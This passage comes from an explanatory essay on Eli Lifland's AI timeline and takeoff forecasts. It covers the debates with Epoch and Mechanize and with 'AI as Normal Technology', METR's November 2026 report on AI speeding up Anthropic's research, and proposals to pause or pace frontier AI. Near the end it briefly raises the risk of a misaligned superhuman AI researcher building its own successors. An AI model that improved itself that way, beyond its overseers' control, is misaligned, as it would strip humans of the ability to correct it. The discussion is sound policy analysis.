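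With one set of Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 38% chance that M exceeds β and a median of five years from automated coder to superintelligence. On AXRP, Lifland gave an all-things-considered median of two years, with a 20% chance of more than about ten. Takeoff can be fast even if M doesn't exceed β, because progress can reach superintelligence before it slows down if AI has made research fast enough at the start.

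Lifland also thinks short timelines make a fast takeoff more likely. If coding is fully automated within a year, that can't have needed much more compute or research, and the remaining steps to superintelligence probably won't need much either.

### Objections from Epoch AI and Mechanize

In 2025 the sharpest disagreement came from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They soon left and, with Tamay Besiroglu, founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. In the takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland answered three of Erdil and Barnett's arguments.

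One disagreement was about diminishing returns. Both sides used a number called r, which plays the same role as M/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Erdil and Barnett thought r was probably near or below 1 once you account for how much research depends on data and on compute for experiments. They argued that even if r began higher, it would soon fall, and software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before the acceleration ended. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implied an r of about 4. Tom Davidson, who had built an earlier and influential takeoff model, estimated r at 2 in 2022 and had lowered his estimate to 1.2 by 2025.

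Part of this gap comes from how people measure software progress. Davidson mainly looked at how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an older system. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new system, which might be vastly more. They noted that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study for billions of years and never play as well as the best computer programs. Davidson had doubled his estimate to allow for such gains, which they thought was too little. They are probably right that measuring only efficiency misses something, but nobody can run 2015's algorithms at the scale needed to find out how much.

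Erdil and Barnett also argued that most of AI's value will come from deploying it across the economy, since research and development (R&D) explains only about a fifth of growth in labour productivity. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted that most of the value might come from outside R&D. But the statistic has little bearing on takeoff, because it measures what has made the economy grow, not whether AI research can speed itself up.

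Finally, Erdil and Barnett thought that AI research needs so many different abilities that companies might automate it after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that companies have the strongest incentive to automate their own research and the easiest access to data about it, and that coding was already one of the jobs most exposed to AI. Events since then have favoured Kokotajlo and Lifland. By November 2026, METR judged that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, well before AI could do most other jobs.

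The objection that compute will limit progress is harder to dismiss. A common version uses Amdahl's law: if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that this holds only if researchers keep doing the same things. Even if coding took half their time and AI couldn't speed it up, progress would triple if AI picked experiments that were three times as valuable.

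That reply is correct, but it makes the forecast depend on how much better than people an AI could be at picking experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed at least 1,000 times better. They argued that the best researchers are far ahead of good ones, with no sign of levelling off at the top, and that companies pay the best researchers enormous salaries. This is decent evidence that an AI could be better than the best humans, but it doesn't show how much better. Researchers also learn to pick experiments partly by seeing how earlier ones turn out, so a shortage of compute could slow improvement in this skill too.

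Modellers have to choose how severe the bottleneck is before running their models. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) multiplies labour by compute, each raised to a power, so extra labour always helps, whereas in the AI Futures Model extra coding labour eventually stops helping. Epoch's model, GATE, allowed software to become at most 10,000 times as efficient by default, while Davidson's model allowed a trillion times.

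Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still holds most of his position. In a November 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that within three years AI would become so much better at using a fixed pool of chips and data that, for example, ten years of progress would happen in six months. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil said the evidence was too weak for high confidence in such a speedup, and his median for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo expected current weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI did all the research. They agreed that even Erdil's probability is high enough that the world needs a serious plan.

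### Common ground with "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, disagree with AI 2027 more broadly. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published the same month as the scenario, they argued that AI will change the world gradually, as earlier technologies did. As *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains, they don't rule out superintelligent models, but they reject a fast takeoff in the next few years. They think AI's impact depends on a slower loop in which companies and institutions adopt a technology, learn from using it and improve it, with regulation and practical obstacles delaying each round.

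In November 2025, the two groups wrote an article together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, but thought it might still be failing at some routine tasks in 2029. Since alignment is unsolved, they wrote, developers can't rely on training alone to make AI safe, and nobody should let AI run critical systems by itself. They wanted transparency from developers, independent audits, and governments able to follow what the companies are doing. They favoured spreading useful AI through the economy and opposed letting a company set off an intelligence explosion in secret.

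Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed that last point even though they consider an explosion unlikely. Most of these measures make sense under either forecast, so the two groups could agree on them without settling how fast AI will improve.

Lifland's team and Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Lifland's team called this their biggest disagreement and expected the process to begin within two to ten years. They argued that by the end of it, AI would be so capable that any list of things it can't do would be irrelevant. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks won't hold back an AI company if it can improve its models using only its own chips and data. But if research needs feedback from use in the real world, Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply to AI companies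 too. Erdil's doubts about data support the second possibility.

### New evidence on the feedback loop

METR's November 2026 report estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and both sides could test their views against this evidence. Many readers took the report only as a reason for shorter timelines. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that it also makes an intelligence explosion more likely, though less clearly so. He divided the feedback loop into three links.

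- **More capable AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before. The amount of useful labour rose quickly while capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.
- **More labour adds to total research effort.** He strengthened this one only slightly. Progress sped up although training compute wasn't growing any faster, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. But compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a mere doubling can't test that. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so a company with a fixed supply of chips might never find them.
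- **More research effort produces more capable AI.** Davidson strengthened this link a little, because METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to faster progress in late 2025.

The links from capability to effort roughly correspond to M, and the link from effort back to capability depends on β. The report is therefore evidence for a higher M, and weaker evidence for a lower β. Davidson pointed out that sceptics can't easily dismiss both, because anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress has to explain it some other way. Unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot, the likely explanation is that research effort produces more progress than people thought.

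Lifland and colleagues used a toy model by Davidson in their November forecasts. In the model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if AI progress can keep accelerating through software improvements alone. Davidson was less confident than they were that it can, and wrote that it "could still go either way". He still expects progress to become much faster once AI automates AI research, even if it doesn't keep accelerating after that.

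## How have his forecasts changed since AI 2027, and what does he want done?

In the nine months after AI 2027 came out, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI later by four years. He then moved it earlier, most sharply in November 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set out their past and current views in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, after articles in the *Guardian* and elsewhere made substantial errors about those views.

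| Date of forecast | Lifland's AGI median | Median for an earlier milestone | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 2060 | none | Starting point |
| 2022 | 2050 | none | AI had beaten his benchmark forecasts |
| April 2025 | 2031 | SC: 2030 | Time horizons were doubling faster |
| July 2025 | 2033 | none | He had corrected errors in the AI 2027 timelines model |
| January 2026 | 2035 | AC: early 2032 | A new model, with less speedup from automated research |
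| April 2026 | about 2033–34 | AC: mid-2030 | Time horizons and coding agents had improved quickly |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | AC: January 2030 | New methods using uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (whole team) | SAR: 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

These rows are not perfectly comparable. AGI here means TED-AI, a definition the team adopted after Lifland's early forecasts. The automated coder is also an easier milestone than the superhuman coder it replaced, so the move from 2030 to early 2032 was a bigger delay than it looks. Since August 2026, the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the team's documentation implied some allowance for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed none.

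In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. The group said this was mainly because the new model handled research automation better. That improvement changed the team's views more than any new data did, and disappointing AI progress had little to do with the later dates.

New data then pointed to faster progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland cut his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4.5. METR had revised its measurements, and the newest models were still on the fast trend that began in 2024. Coding agents were also selling well, with Anthropic's Claude Code bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

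### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

Time horizons were always an awkward basis for these forecasts. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upward. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

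An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks uplift minus 1. It assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a coding uplift of 2x today, a doubling every five months, and 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

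Counting from August 2026, that ends in May 2028.

The first input is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff estimated 4x on average in an April survey. If the true figure were 1.2x, the same calculation would give 6.6 doublings, ending in spring 2029.

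The doubling time is no more certain. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model at the time, was ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both sensed that uplift was growing more slowly. The forecast depends heavily on this number. With a doubling time of eight months and Kokotajlo's other inputs, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2029.

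The team's other new method uses revenue. It starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed what revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends partly on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

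With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because he chose all the inputs himself and the forecasters admitted that they might have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views. Lifland disclosed that he had looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling his uplift inputs.

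Lifland also raised two inputs for research taste after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. He now estimates that AI's taste improves by 2.3 standard deviations of the human range for each year of normal progress, up from 2.1, and that the best researchers' taste is worth 4 times the median researcher's, up from 3.7.

He then adjusted the model's output by hand. He moved the automated coder's arrival later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and slightly later still because the model doesn't treat data separately, and data could run short where synthetic data isn't good enough. He made the takeoff faster because AI could also automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy. His final median for the automated coder was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027.

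Lifland defended the first adjustment by pointing to his record. In April 2025 he had predicted a later arrival for the superhuman coder than his preferred model did, and by August 2026 he thought his date looked more accurate than the model's. Within three months, he expected AI to reach a harder milestone than the superhuman coder in 2027.

### How AI 2027 has held up

The scenario contains many dated numbers, so the team could also forecast by checking how far reality had fallen behind it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1x meant on schedule and 0.5x meant half as fast as predicted. They averaged within categories first and got 58–66%, depending on the method, which they summarised as about 65%. A plain average of all the predictions gives 75%, but they thought that was a worse indicator. At 65% of the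 predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or somewhat later if growth in compute and staff slows.

By August, more data had raised the estimate to 70–90%. The "Coding Automation" chapter, set in early 2026, had matched events well. Chinese companies were about four months behind on the ECI, compared with six months in the scenario, though the team suspected the true gap was more than four months.

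The chapter for mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, China's government has merged the country's AI projects by then, but nothing like that seems to have happened. OpenBrain can also keep out professional criminal hackers in the story, which Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably do. The team said its biggest error was its forecast of how much the public would care about AI, although it wondered whether it had picked a bad survey to measure this.

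AI 2027's most important error for timelines was overestimating uplift, the boost AI gives to software research. By the team's own estimate, uplift in February was only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Part of the gap arose because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Good predictions about benchmark scores and data centres couldn't make up for this error, because the whole scenario depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. For most of 2026, this was a good reason to think AI 2027 was right about the technology but wrong about the feedback loop.

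### METR's report and the November update

That changed on 5 November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing the scores of released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

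The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

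People close to the subject still took the study seriously. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

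Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 1.7x, a figure that follows from attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive on the team.

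They then extrapolated in several ways to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR):

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
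| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain acceleration | during 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of labour uplift | mid-2028 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use a short run of data from one company. The team got the earliest date by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The model had treated such futures as very unlikely, so this date also depends on outlying runs of a model that had just failed. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later. The team looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

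The slower methods are more persuasive. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste assumes no further acceleration and still gives a SAR in 2027.

All the authors, including Lifland, forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. This was a large change for Lifland, who in August had given even an automated coder only a 50% chance of arriving before 2030. He had been the team's cautious member, but he now expected roughly what AI 2027 describes, on nearly its original schedule.

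### Did they update too far?

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks they went slightly too far. He put the probability of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. His main complaint is that forecasters should have listened earlier to the companies, which had been describing this acceleration for months.

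Karthik Tadepalli disagrees much more. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI probably explains much less of the speedup than METR thought. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. A model by Greenblatt predicts that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24x faster with no extra help from AI.

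Tadepalli also distrusts what staff say about their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported uplifts of up to 12x. He had used 7x in his earlier analysis, enough to speed up overall progress by about 1.6x in Greenblatt's model. But he worked out that if 7x were right, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a labour uplift of about 1.3x, which would make overall progress only 1.10x to 1.12x faster.

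This is the best argument against the November forecast, though it probably overstates the case. The OpenAI question excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and Anthropic may be ahead. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies. Simply multiplying his two effects, 1.24 and 1.12, gives about 1.4x, which is well short of a doubling but within METR's range, and it matches the estimate that includes other companies' models. So the public evidence can't rule out that AI is contributing modestly and extra chips account for much of the rest.

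The cause matters for the forecast because progress from AI uplift can speed up further progress, while a company can't keep raising the growth rate of its experiment compute for long. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has caught up with the leaders in public models, although its research automation figures look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Catching up should have been hard if AI uplift already determined which company was ahead.

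In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the forecasts with data on the tasks that OpenAI's and Google's staff give to AI. He estimated that METR's trend implied an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 predicted.

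Naam's comparison is strong evidence against reading time horizons as a measure of everyday work. It is weaker evidence against Lifland's November forecast, which relies mainly on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Naam considers the replies that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two and that some of the tasks are impossible. The second reply is a strong one at an 80% threshold, because if more than a fifth of the requests are too vague or too broken for anyone to complete, an AI can't reach 80% even on short ones. Still, his data suggest that a doubling in benchmark progress may bring much less than a doubling in useful research.

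Even if a SAR does arrive in 2027, TED-AI might not follow quickly. Tadepalli points out that METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, so its results don't show whether an AI researcher can soon master medicine, law or management. People with long timelines usually expect the delay in those fields, where data is hard to collect. A variant of the team's model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives a sense of the possible delay. It separates judgment that experiments can easily test from judgment about whether a result has real value. If both improve at the team's rate, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, but if the second improves at a sixth of that rate, it arrives in February 2029. Both the one-sixth rate and the assumption that the two improve at the same rate are guesses.

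### What he wants done

Lifland had turned to policy before the November update. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he wrote with Kokotajlo, Larsen, Dean, Greenblatt and Halstead. In it, the team argues for an international agreement, and the subtitle describes the plan as "the least bad plan we currently know of". *How to pace the US frontier*, with Lifland as first author, followed in August and made what the team called tentative proposals for domestic US regulation. "Pacing" means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI without necessarily stopping it. One way to do this is to limit the compute that companies may use for development. The team changed its model that summer partly to estimate the effects of such limits.

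By November Lifland and colleagues were writing more urgently, calling for companies to pause frontier development or substantially limit its pace, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They also thought China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the model itself.

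The obvious objection is that China might not pause. If its companies are only four months behind, or even twice that, a year-long American pause could give them the lead and leave the most advanced AI with developers who never agreed to any safety measures. The risk of theft partly answers this objection, since China might steal a SAR that an American company raced to build. But that doesn't make a long pause by one country safe. A pause of a few months would fit within the American lead. If alignment takes longer, the plan depends on an agreement with China. By the team's own grading, China has not yet given AI the priority that AI 2027 expected.
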